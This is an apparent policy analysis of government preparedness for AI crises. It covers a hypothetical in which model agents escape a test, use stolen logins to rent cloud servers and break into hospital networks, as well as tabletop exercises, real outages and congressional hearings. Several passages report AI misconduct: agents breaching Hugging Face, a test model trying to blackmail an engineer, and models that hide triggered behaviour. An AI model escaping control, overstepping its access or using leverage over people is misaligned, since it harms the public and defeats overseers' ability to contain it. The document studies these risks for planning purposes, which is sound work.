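Officials can decide what a plan must be able to do by asking the three questions from FEMA's national risk assessment about an AI scenario: what the threats are, what effects they would have, and what would be needed in response.

In a hypothetical case, agents from an unreleased model escape from a test. They use stolen logins to rent servers from three cloud companies and run copies of the model there. They then break into poorly defended networks, including hospital networks, to find more computing power.

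After the Hugging Face breach, the escape is realistic enough, but the self-copying is more speculative. Self-copying would also be hard to manage, because the evidence would be spread among companies that may never have dealt with each other.

Planners need at least rough numbers to estimate the effects of an incident. If 40 hospitals lose their records for five days and each postpones 30 operations a day, 6,000 patients wait longer for surgery. The response can also cause disruption, because a cloud company that disconnects a whole data centre to stop the AI agents will cut off unrelated customers, some of which may be hospitals.

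To answer the question about needs, planners turn these effects into targets with deadlines. The government might need to reach someone with authority at each of the three cloud companies within an hour, have the suspect accounts suspended within six hours, and get paper forms and extra staff to 40 hospitals within a day. Planners then compare these targets with what they could do tonight. If they have a working phone number for only one of the cloud companies, their first job is to get numbers for the other two.

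### The first 48 hours

Suppose an AI developer calls the government at nine on a Friday evening to say it may have lost control of a model. Staff were able to stop the copies on the company's own servers but not those on about 300 rented ones, and nobody can explain some of the transfers in the logs.

| Hour | Decision | Who could make it today | Where authority is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Treat this as an emergency rather than a faulty test | The developer | No agreed threshold exists, and no federal official clearly has the job of deciding |
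| 1 | Choose whom in government to call | The developer | CAISI, the FBI, Homeland Security and the White House could all plausibly take the call |
| 2 | Halt related models and tests | The developer | Whether anyone could compel a company that refused |
| 3 | Name a lead agency | The White House | Commerce has the AI testers, Homeland Security the emergency staff and the FBI the investigators |
| 6 | Suspend the rented servers | Each cloud company, for its own customers | Whether anyone could make them all act at once, or reach servers abroad |
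| 8 | Warn hospitals and other likely targets | Any agency, or the developer | Whether the developer must share the technical details they need |
| 12 | Tell the public | The White House, or the developer | Who speaks first, and who corrects the other |
| 18 | Disconnect a hospital's network | The hospital | Who sets priorities if dozens need help |
| 24 | Delete the model or keep a copy for study | The developer | Whether investigators could insist on a copy, and who would guard it |
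| 36 | Ask other governments to act | The State Department | Who, if anyone, can declare an international AI emergency |
| 48 | Declare the emergency over | Nobody clearly | What would prove that no copies remain |

The developer makes or shares in most of the early decisions, and a cautious lawyer might advise it to wait until it knows more. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. In this scenario the developer calls before any hospital has failed, so it could argue that the 15-day limit applies. In September 2026 campaign groups including ARI (2026) complained to Senate leaders that companies' voluntary transparency commitments go only as far as the companies allow.

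At hour 6, the lead agency has to choose between speed and coordination. If one cloud company suspends its servers first, agents on the other two may notice and move. If all three wait until they can act in the same minute, the agents have longer to spread. Suppose the number of servers they run on doubles every six hours. The initial 300 would become 600 by hour 6, 1,200 by hour 12 and 76,800 by hour 48. Spending six hours finding the right person at the third company would double the number of servers to suspend. Growth like this is why Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

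A message to the public at hour 12 will be incomplete. An official can say which services are affected, what hospitals are doing and when the next announcement will come, and admit that nobody yet knows how far the agents have spread. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* also raises the question of who speaks for the authorities when people's feeds are full of false messages. If officials named that person months earlier, reporters would at least know whom to call.

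Deciding when to stand down is harder than in most emergencies. Firefighters can see when a fire is out, but a copy of the model on a switched-off disk leaves no trace on a network. The government would probably have to settle for a rule, such as standing down after two weeks without suspicious activity at any of the cloud companies, and keep watching afterwards.

### The outages of November 2026

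American officials faced the opposite problem in November 2026, when many systems failed and people suspected AI. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports a global failure of Microsoft's email and workplace services on 11 November. On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours, its longest nationwide stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase and United Airlines had problems on 16 November, as did Apple, Marriott and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) on 17 November.

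The outages turned out to have ordinary causes. Microsoft found a defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer. Workers replacing copper wire with fibre-optic cable at an FAA site in Arkansas flooded the network with data and overwhelmed an older system, according to ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026). JPMorgan had a software bug, and Apple had a bad update. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or came from a cyberattack, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

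Official statements about the string of tech outages did not wholly reassure the public. President Trump said "It's fine" and the White House said there was "no crisis", but Senators Josh Hawley and Jack Reed wanted the pattern explained (The Straits Times, *As string of tech outages raises alarm, Trump says everything is ‘fine’*, 2026). The outages set off panic buying, according to *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026). Officials seem to have been right, but they would probably have convinced more people by listing what they had checked.

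A plan with a single trigger would have served them badly here, because a government's possible responses have very different costs. A low trigger would have had agencies shutting down AI systems because of a cabling job in Arkansas, while a high one might have missed a real attack until it was too late. If acting needlessly would cost C, and acting on a real incident would avoid harm worth L, acting makes sense when the probability of a real incident exceeds C/L. Suppose that catching a runaway AI system early would avoid $1 billion of harm. A round of questions that costs $1 million is then worthwhile if the probability is above 0.1%, while disconnecting several data centres at a cost of $500 million requires a probability above 50%.

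An emergency plan needs one trigger for asking questions and a stricter one for using emergency powers. Officials might start asking questions when two nationally important services fail within three days, or when a developer finds its agents using access they were forbidden to use in a test. They would ask each operator what changed just before the failure, and each frontier developer whether it could account for every agent it was running. They would use emergency powers only with evidence that an AI system was running outside anyone's control, such as the discovery of agents that a developer couldn't stop or of the same agents in two unrelated networks.

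Under this plan, officials would have started asking questions on 13 November, after the FAA followed Microsoft. Nothing in the explanations that companies and agencies gave over the next few days would have met the stricter test. The government would have avoided a false alarm and could have told the public exactly whom it had asked.

Officials need to watch for more than outages. That same month, unidentified hackers broke into an unclassified CIA system that handles publicly available intelligence, Grantham-Philips and colleagues reported. Hackers can steal data without taking a system offline. The breach of Hugging Face didn't depend on a public service failing either. In that case, the useful signal would have been a report from the developer, and OpenAI's staff had the information for one weeks before the agents got in.

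The NSA outage is hard to classify. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, and agencies rushed to repair them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including those at the NSA, had not come back up properly after the repairs. An official asked whether AI was involved could therefore have answered yes or no. For an emergency plan, a better question is whether stopping an AI system would help, and at the NSA it would not have.

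A trigger can fit past events and still go off too often to be useful. Suppose nationally important services fail 20 times a year, at random times. About 15% of the failures will come within three days of the previous one, so staff would investigate chance clusters about three times a year. With 100 failures, they would investigate more than once a week and soon stop taking the alarms seriously. The agency would have to choose its list of important services carefully and revise it after a year of actual alarms.

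### Does China have a plan, and does Australia lack one?

Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* says China is the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. Both authors work at Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that campaigns for better preparation, and one of them runs it.

The claim about China is partly right. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) confirms that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area that needs "mass monitoring and prevention". It takes this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes. But listing AI security in a general plan does not make anyone responsible for ordering a data centre to shut down. The Open Forum article also mentions national guidelines with severity levels and four response phases, which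 sound closer to a working plan. It is hard to establish whether China is the only country with anything like this, since governments keep some of their emergency plans secret.

Australia's National AI Plan, released in December 2025, commits the government to handling AI incidents within its existing crisis framework. That framework assigns a lead minister to each type of hazard, but according to the article, AI is not one of them, so Australia appears to have no published AI crisis plan. The government said it was assessing how AI harms fit into the framework, so it may yet add one. China also put AI into a general plan, and the main difference is that China's plan names AI. The gap between the two countries is therefore narrower than the article implies.

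Other governments have parts of a plan. The European Union and California have reporting duties, and Britain has a testing institute. The United States has guides to handling cyber incidents, which Egan and colleagues want the government to update with help from AI companies.

### Are general emergency plans enough?

Many emergency managers would say they don't need a plan for AI. A hospital without its records has the same problem whether the cause is an AI agent, a criminal or a flood, and its staff need the same paper forms. The airlines, banks and agencies hit in November restored their services without an AI plan. Separate plans for every new hazard also go out of date, and the small offices that maintain them have other work.

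The Open Forum article argues that AI incidents do not fit the plans for cyberattacks, the closest available. Australia defines a cyber incident as one that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data or systems. No system is breached when an AI model helps someone make a biological weapon, and when a model evades its operators and copies itself, the harm comes from the model's own behaviour. Officials who used the cyber plan would convene the wrong people and have the wrong instructions.

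The weapon example is the weaker of the two because health agencies would respond to the resulting outbreak as they would to any other, and the only new decision would be whether to restrict the model. Even a runaway model may fit the cyber plan better than the article suggests, because it is likely to break into other people's computers. The agents at Hugging Face did this, and a cybersecurity team was the right one to stop them.

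The cyber plan gave no reason to ask AI companies whether the intruder was theirs. Calling every frontier developer on the day Hugging Face announced the breach might have shortened the four days it took to trace the agents to OpenAI, though OpenAI would first have had to search its own records.

General plans would cover hospitals and much of the public warning in the 48-hour example. They would not help anyone decide whether a developer's odd test result was an emergency, get three cloud companies to act together, or judge when the last copy was gone. A short AI supplement to the existing plans could cover these gaps and would be easier to maintain than a separate plan. Somebody would still have to keep the phone numbers current, which is one argument for a permanent office. One purpose of exercises like RAND's, in which participants play the president's national security advisers, is to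 find out whether people answer those numbers.

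## Crisis exercises for officials

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which participants play officials responding to an invented crisis. Players may discover within minutes that nobody in the room has a phone number for one of the cloud companies involved. An agency needs a drill, in which staff actually make the call, to find out whether anyone at the company would answer on a Friday evening.

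The designers first decide what they want to learn, then write a crisis that makes participants face that question. They give each participant a role, such as secretary of state, with the interests and duties of that office. A facilitator, who often plays a role too, opens with a briefing, and the participants ask questions, argue about what is happening and choose a response. At a set point the facilitator adds new information, called an inject, which usually makes matters worse. In a scenario about escaped AI agents, the inject might be a call from a hospital that has just lost its records, or a letter from a cloud company's lawyers refusing to suspend any accounts. The participants then decide again, often with fewer options.

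In the debrief after the exercise, participants step out of their roles and discuss what they would do differently and what they lacked. The organisers turn their notes into an after-action report, which records what was learned from an exercise or a real emergency and what should change. The report is most useful when every change has a named owner and a deadline.

Some organisers run exercises mainly to teach. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a session at a Washington symposium that April. Participants heard about the institute's research on AI risks, then played the CIA, the State Department, China and others as ambiguous intelligence came in about a possible loss of control at an AI company. One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it. He had learned something, but nobody can judge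 from his remark whether he would recognise a real warning.

Other organisers want to test an existing plan, and they succeed if they find a fault in it. Researchers want to learn from the participants, so they run the same scenario several times and keep careful notes. One session can serve several purposes, but these can conflict. For example, a teacher should correct a participant's misunderstanding, while a researcher may want to see how it affects the rest of the exercise.

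### Robot Insurgency

RAND, an American research organisation, runs its Day After AGI exercises mainly for research. According to Girven, it had held 52 sessions in about a year by October 2025, using nine scenarios. The scenarios, including one called Cyber Surprise, ranged from economic disruption to runaway agents. Each session lasts two hours, involves 10 to 16 people and requires no preparation, so senior officials can find time for it and RAND can repeat it often.

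*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercise sessions held over two months, starting in spring 2025. Participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. The facilitator played the national security adviser.

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
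|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior US officials ("principals") | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND and elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

Current and former officials filled only 17 of the 50 places. They made up the entire fourth group but only one of the 12 people in the third, so a conclusion that all four groups reached is more persuasive than one reached by only one group. RAND invited people from the defence, state, treasury and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies, and looked first for those whose offices already dealt with AI. Officials who had never thought about AI may well have reacted differently.

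In the first turn, an expert briefed the group on a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The attackers had struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. Other countries reported similar attacks. The group had to advise the president although nobody knew who was responsible.

In the second turn, set a week later, investigators had traced the attack to AI agents that no one controlled. The agents had spread through networks around the world and begun taking over factories. They had no known motive and did not communicate.

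Participants' advice in the first turn depended on whom they blamed for the incident. If they blamed China, they considered it an act of war and called for a forceful response, including steps to pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If they blamed a rogue AI system, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help.

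Participants therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Because further attacks were possible, participants leaned towards more aggressive measures, even disruptive ones.

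In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the agents but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Every group also wanted international cooperation, including with China. Two groups discussed the public's role but could not agree on it. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy potentially dangerous machines, while others feared they would wreck equipment the country needed to recover. Smith and colleagues do not report a final recommendation from each group.

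The participants found seven capabilities missing:

- a way to shut down selected vehicles, robots and infrastructure, together with the companies that make and run them
- rapid analysis of an unfamiliar AI model, including who owned it and whether the attack was an accident
- options for deterring other states from exploiting the crisis
- means of counterattacking the agents
- communications that the agents could not have compromised, which only one group raised
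- backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care
- a channel to Beijing, set up in advance, for discussing a rogue AI system

They also wanted ready-made plans for informing the public, involving other governments, shutting down infrastructure without causing a second disaster, keeping AI research going during a cyberattack, and dealing with a non-human opponent.

Participants noted that most of the technical talent needed to analyse and fight the agents works for private companies. But several of the other gaps were in diplomacy, spare equipment and agreements with industry. Hiring machine-learning researchers would not give an agency a channel to Beijing, for example. This fits the argument of Wasil and colleagues that governments need planners as well as technical experts. However, RAND's note-takers used some judgement, recording capabilities that the discussion only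 implied as well as those that participants asked for.

RAND published the report in October 2025, and a real case has since supported its emphasis on tracing an attack. In July 2026, Hugging Face announced a breach, and it took another four days to connect the intruders with OpenAI.

### The same method with other crises

In the *Two Moonshots* exercise, participants first learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to achieve artificial general intelligence within 12 months. An American company then says it has already achieved it and asks for government support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, report that participants in six runs needed to judge whether such technical claims were true. Those more worried about falling behind China recommended accelerating American work or countering China's. Those more worried about safety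 were prepared to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Both groups had heard the same briefing, so their prior beliefs seem to have shaped their advice a good deal.

The *Viral Uplift* scenario begins with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, which causes a pandemic while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of the exercise with 119 participants, who disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. These measures would also help in a natural outbreak, so a health minister could justify paying for them even without finding the scenario plausible.

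RAND's European branch, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI institute, used the method in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented AI model whose developer the government had funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. Restricting the model would have meant admitting a failure and damaging a national champion. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model that anyone could download, and the government lost its leverage over FlowGPT.

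Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, found that officials without an agreed trigger spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis instead of responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer's account of the model's risks. The scenario involved a fairly ordinary kind of misuse, yet officials still struggled with questions that an emergency plan should settle beforehand.

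### Exercises with companies, planners and emergency services

On 13 June 2024 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts met for four hours at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia. They came from companies including OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, and from the FBI, the NSA and other agencies. They worked through a cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system.

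Clayton Romans, a CISA official, said the exercise helped the agency work out whom to contact at the companies during an AI incident, and helped the companies work out whom to contact in government, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*. This is a modest gain, but it could save hours in an emergency.

CISA was also writing a playbook for sharing information about AI incidents. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, participants in a second exercise tried out a draft with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025. Exercises that test a plan should work this way, with people using the draft while its writers can still change it.

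The June exercise, however, dealt with attacks on AI systems. OpenAI took part, but practising how to respond to such attacks would not have taught its staff to recognise that their own agents were hacking somebody else.

A cyber wargame that the US Army held with industry in May 2026 also produced lessons about organisation rather than technology. General Eubank of Army Cyber Command said he had written down 19 things "and none of them are a product" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The biggest was that the command had to decide how much risk to accept in letting AI agents act.

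Canada's version was closer to a planning workshop than a simulated emergency. On 26 March 2025 the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, brought about 30 people together in Ottawa for a day. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. They had received a background paper and considered five versions of the world in 2030, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe:

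- AI progress stalls near today's level.
- AI becomes very capable but stops short of matching people at everything, and societies come to depend on it too heavily.
- Two or more companies or states control superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, and may go to war.
- A single company or state controls it and can dominate everyone else.
- Nobody controls it.

The organisers' main recommendation was to prepare for all five futures. Some measures, which they called "no regrets", would help in most of them, such as monitoring AI incidents and storing essential knowledge offline in case the internet has to be shut down. Others were "necessary bets" that matter mainly in one future, such as an enforceable international halt to superintelligence research. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that governments may have to start on both kinds at once, because waiting to see which future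 arrives could leave too little time to prepare.

The exercise in Fairfax County, Virginia, on 30 January 2025 dealt with much more immediate threats. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* (2025) describes a meeting of public safety officials, federal officials and AI experts at the county's emergency operations centre. After presentations on how AI was improving, they discussed how people could use existing AI tools to disrupt emergency services, and what threats experts expected over the next 6 to 12 months. The possible consequences ranged from slower responses to long shutdowns. For people who run 911 call centres, this was probably a better introduction than a scenario about superintelligence in 2030. The Center campaigns for stronger AI safety rules, and its director called the discussions a "wake-up call". A list of what the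 county changed afterwards would make that claim more convincing.

### Members of Congress against an AI opponent

The published descriptions of Robot Insurgency, the CISA exercise, the Canadian workshop and the Fairfax session list no legislators among the participants. Members of the US House played a different game on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* that they weighed responses to simulated Chinese attacks on American infrastructure.

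*Red Kraken*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an exercise about a crisis over Taiwan in 2027. Members of the Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China, from both parties, played Washington. The paper is named after the AI agent that played Beijing, which CSIS had trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and the AI software that schedules cargo. A side won a target by placing three more tokens there than its opponent.

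The members spread their defences, and Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for three to five days. When the members protected the main transport hubs, Red Kraken added attacks on the software and IT services that connect shippers with the military. In the last move, it targeted the data that planners use to route cargo, so that they would make bad decisions while their systems still appeared to work.

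CSIS concluded that an adaptive attacker moves towards whatever the defender leaves exposed. That is realistic, but it also follows from the scoring. Suppose each side had 30 tokens and the members put three on each of the ten targets. An attacker that could see this would need only six tokens to win a target, so it could win five. To be safe everywhere, the members would need 28 tokens on each target, or 280 in all. With only 30, they would always leave a gap for an attacker that moved second, even one that knew nothing about China.

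The members still had to decide what to leave undefended, as they do when they write a budget. CSIS wants Congress to go further and test draft bills against such an agent. It has an interest in the idea, because it proposes that think tanks "like CSIS" help with the tests. Because the game had a hostile state behind every attack, it would have prepared the members better for a Chinese operation than for the news OpenAI released that day.

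### What governments did with pandemic lessons

Nobody can yet compare an AI exercise with a real catastrophe of the kind it simulated, but the comparison is possible for pandemics because Britain and the United States both held large exercises shortly before COVID-19.

In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of an influenza pandemic run by Public Health England. The organisers concluded that Britain's plans and resources were not sufficient for a severe pandemic, and listed 22 detailed lessons. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard that the government had completed work on eight of them by June 2020. The government did not publish the Cygnus report until October 2020.

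One reason was competition for staff. The National Audit Office, which audits the British government, reported in 2021 that the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit had assigned 56 of its 94 staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. The unit delayed other work as a result. Officials did draft emergency legislation after Cygnus, which they later used as a basis for the Coronavirus Act 2020.

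The US exercise, Crimson Contagion, ran from January to August 2019. The Department of Health and Human Services led federal agencies and 12 states through a simulated influenza pandemic that began in China and was expected to kill 586,000 Americans. Participants were confused about which federal agency was in charge, and found that the country could not make enough protective equipment and medicines. The department completed its after-action report in January 2020, the same month that the United States confirmed its first COVID-19 case.

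That left almost no time to act, so Crimson Contagion is weak evidence that governments ignore what they learn. Cygnus is stronger evidence, because Britain had more than three years to act. Even so, in January 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, still listed unclear roles among the persistent deficiencies in the department's leadership of health emergencies.

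The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended in 2024 that the government hold a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, publish the findings within three months and produce an action plan within six. No such duty applies to RAND's AI exercises, so no department has to respond when Smith and colleagues say that Washington needs a channel to Beijing.

It is also unclear how much participants gain. Organisers have mostly reported what they said during the exercises, though a direct test would be cheap. An agency could randomly choose half of 40 officials to play first. A month later, it could send all 40 the same ten short reports, a few of which contained a real warning, and then let the other half play. If those who had played first were no better at identifying the warnings and naming whom to call, the agency could use the two hours for something else.

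### Lessons that come from the script

Exercise Cygnus began in the seventh week of a simulated influenza pandemic, when the virus had already spread across the country. Participants practised coping with mass illness and death, and had little reason to ask how they might have stopped the virus earlier. Exercise Alice, a smaller British exercise held earlier, in February 2016, simulated an outbreak of the coronavirus MERS and raised questions about contact tracing and quarantine. The Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

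AI exercises have the same weakness, in that their scenarios shape their conclusions. Robot Insurgency withheld the attacker's identity, and participants concluded that the government must be able to identify attackers. If the scenario had begun with a developer reporting that it had lost control of a model, they would probably have talked more about who could order the cloud companies to act. Three of Canada's five scenarios included superintelligence by 2030, and the organisers, unsurprisingly, recommended preparing for it.

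Designers are aware of this. Girven describes RAND's goal as preparedness rather than prediction, which is reasonable as long as nobody uses the results as a forecast. Cass-Beggs and da Mota say that people probably could not control a superintelligent system built by 2030. They included scenarios in which people do control one, partly to show how much AI developers' plans depend on that assumption. CSIS let an AI agent choose the attacks so that the game could change with the players' decisions, but CSIS staff chose the targets, the scoring and the training material.

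RAND also repeats each scenario with different people. This helps to show whether a conclusion depends on the participants, but not whether the script is misleading, since every group reads the same one. Comparing scenarios is more informative. Participants wanted independent technical assessment in Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and the European exercises, whose scenarios were quite different, though RAND helped write all three.

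The most promising idea in the Robot Insurgency report is to vary the scenario in future exercises. Smith and colleagues suggest giving participants better-protected infrastructure, or the ability to trace the attack quickly, and seeing whether it helps. If a group that knows the culprit on the first day still can't agree on a response, the difficulty of tracing attacks was not the main problem.

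They could also run a version in which AI is not the cause. The nationwide grounding of flights in November 2026 raised fears of a cyberattack, but ABC News reported that the cause was cable work in Arkansas. In Robot Insurgency the rogue agents are always real, so a participant who wants to shut down data centres in the first turn will feel vindicated in the second. If the second turn sometimes revealed a cabling fault, participants would have more reason to ask questions before shutting anything down.

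## Congressional hearings and forums

Almost all members of Congress attend hearings, but few will ever take part in a crisis exercise. At a hearing, a committee questions witnesses, usually in public, and keeps their testimony and submissions as an official record. *Oversight of A.I* (2023), the Senate Judiciary Committee's web page for a hearing that July, still has the witnesses' written testimony available to download, so anyone can compare it with what happened later.

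Hearings also put pressure on witnesses. A chief executive who must explain a breach on camera has a reason to find out beforehand what happened, and an agency head who expects questions about emergency plans has a reason to write some. A committee can subpoena a witness who refuses to come. It can also put witnesses under oath, and anyone who then knowingly lies can be prosecuted for perjury.

Members also learn about AI in less formal meetings.

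| Format | Who can usually watch | Oath | What the public can read afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | Anyone | Often | A transcript, written testimony and written answers |
| Roundtable | Varies | Rarely | Often only press reports |
| Closed forum | Invited participants | No | Perhaps written statements |
| Briefing | Members and their staff | Rarely | Usually nothing |

In a briefing, a company can describe an unrepaired software flaw without telling attackers about it, but voters can't check later what it said.

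The committee's majority-party chair invites most of the witnesses to a hearing. House rules entitle the minority to call some too, and in practice it usually gets one on each panel. The rules also give each member five minutes for both questions and answers, so if a member speaks for one minute and four witnesses reply, each has a minute. The chair may allow further rounds, and members can send written questions afterwards, but a witness can often avoid a subject by talking until the time runs out.

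### What Congress heard in 2023

The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held the best-known early hearings. On 16 May 2023 its chair, Richard Blumenthal, opened with a recording of an AI clone of his voice, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Judiciary OpenAI Hearing* (2023). Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) lists the witnesses as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University.

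Senators spent much of that hearing on what the government should do. Altman supported a national regulator, which Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham also discussed. Montgomery wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself (O'Brien, 2023). Senator John Kennedy asked each witness what laws they would make if they were "king or queen for a day" (WorkLife, 2023). The Office of Sen. Josh Hawley's *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023) highlighted his concerns about elections and companies' legal liability.

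The July hearing covered catastrophic threats in more depth. A second *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) records testimony from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Amodei gave a forecast about biological weapons that turned out to be partly right. Bengio said AI might match human intelligence within a few years or a few decades, and guessed that good regulation could make a rogue AI a hundred times less likely. Russell proposed a kill switch that must operate if an AI system broke into other computers or copied itself.

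Blumenthal pointed out that AI companies had no duty to report unexpected dangers and nowhere to report them. All three witnesses favoured a reporting duty, but federal law still imposed none three years later, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Congress had both warnings in its own records, so a lack of warning can't explain why it didn't act.

Written testimony lets witnesses include evidence that won't fit into a short speech. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, described an experiment at MIT in which chatbots took an hour to suggest four possible pandemic pathogens to students and explain how to make them from synthetic DNA. This example would have given senators who read it a more precise idea of the threat. The experiment showed that chatbots would supply the information, but it did not test whether the students could have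 done the laboratory work.

From September to December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and three colleagues held nine closed AI Insight Forums. Public hearings continued alongside them. Miller (2023), in *Transcript*, notes that Senate subcommittees held two AI hearings the day before the first forum.

The last two forums took place on 6 December. Participants in one, "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", included Bengio, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that AI smarter than people could cause human extinction. Bourgon said that nobody knew how to make such systems safe and that governments needed a way to halt their development. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and investor who also took part, wrote afterwards that he still worried that regulators might stifle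 innovation and open-source software in the name of safety.

The national security forum included people from the defence industry, such as Alex Karp of the software company Palantir, along with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a civil liberties group, attended to raise the risks of the government's own use of AI. Schumer's office published written statements from participants in both forums, but without transcripts outsiders can't tell which claims the senators questioned or how they reacted.

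In May 2024, after nine forums with many of the best-informed people in the field, the four senators published a policy roadmap. It asked committees to work out how likely artificial general intelligence was and how much danger it would pose, the central question, which the forums had left open.

The House set up its own bipartisan task force in February 2024, with 24 members. The task force consulted more than 100 experts and published a report that December with 66 findings and 89 recommendations. The report was a broad guide to AI policy, with chapters on national security, energy, farming, health care and 11 other subjects, but none on loss of control. It did not describe what early signs of a runaway system might look like.

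### From general alarm to particular threats

On 25 March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND gave a Senate Armed Services subcommittee a more organised account of the dangers. Mitre asked what the government would do if a company announced an AI system equal to a million of the world's best programmers. He set out five problems that artificial general intelligence could cause:

- One country might gain a decisive weapon, such as the ability to disable an enemy's computer networks in a single strike.
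- The balance of military and economic power might shift more gradually as some countries adopted AI better than others.
- AI might teach people without expertise to make dangerous weapons.
- An AI system might act on its own, outside anyone's control.
- Countries might become less stable while they raced to build the technology, even if nobody had yet succeeded.

Mitre also recommended that officials plan for specific emergencies, including a loss of control and a sudden Chinese lead. His list helps members see that these threats need different responses, since a strategy for outpacing China might address the first and make the fifth worse. But he gave no probabilities or dates, so a senator who could fund work on only one threat would not have known which to choose.

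Three months later, at a House hearing about competition with China, some members asked about American AI systems. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi warned of "extreme risks" if the Chinese Communist Party dominated AI, according to the official transcript (U.S. Congress, 2025). Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that he also said nobody should release an AI system, American or Chinese, before knowing it was safe.

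Representative Neal Dunn asked Jack Clark of Anthropic about a test in which one of the company's models tried to blackmail an engineer, and about research on models that behave normally until something activates them. *Congress Asks Better Questions* reports that Clark tried to reassure him, and Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt much better. Dunn or his staff had evidently picked out particular research results and seen why they mattered, which is an example of threat awareness.

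Members' attention was more scattered at a House Oversight subcommittee roundtable on 16 April 2026 (Office of Rep. Dave Min, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026). SecurityWeek's *Lawmakers Gathered Quietly to Talk About AI* describes questions about sensitive federal data, faked pornography, military AI that might refuse orders, and energy use. Representative Eric Burlison asked how congressional districts could attract AI companies, and Representative Eli Crane asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, said he didn't think AI would kill people but wanted serious federal funding for safety research.

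The roundtable let members raise almost any concern, but nobody could have explored many of them in depth. A member who left unsure whether to worry more about human extinction or the price of electricity would have had trouble deciding what to do next.

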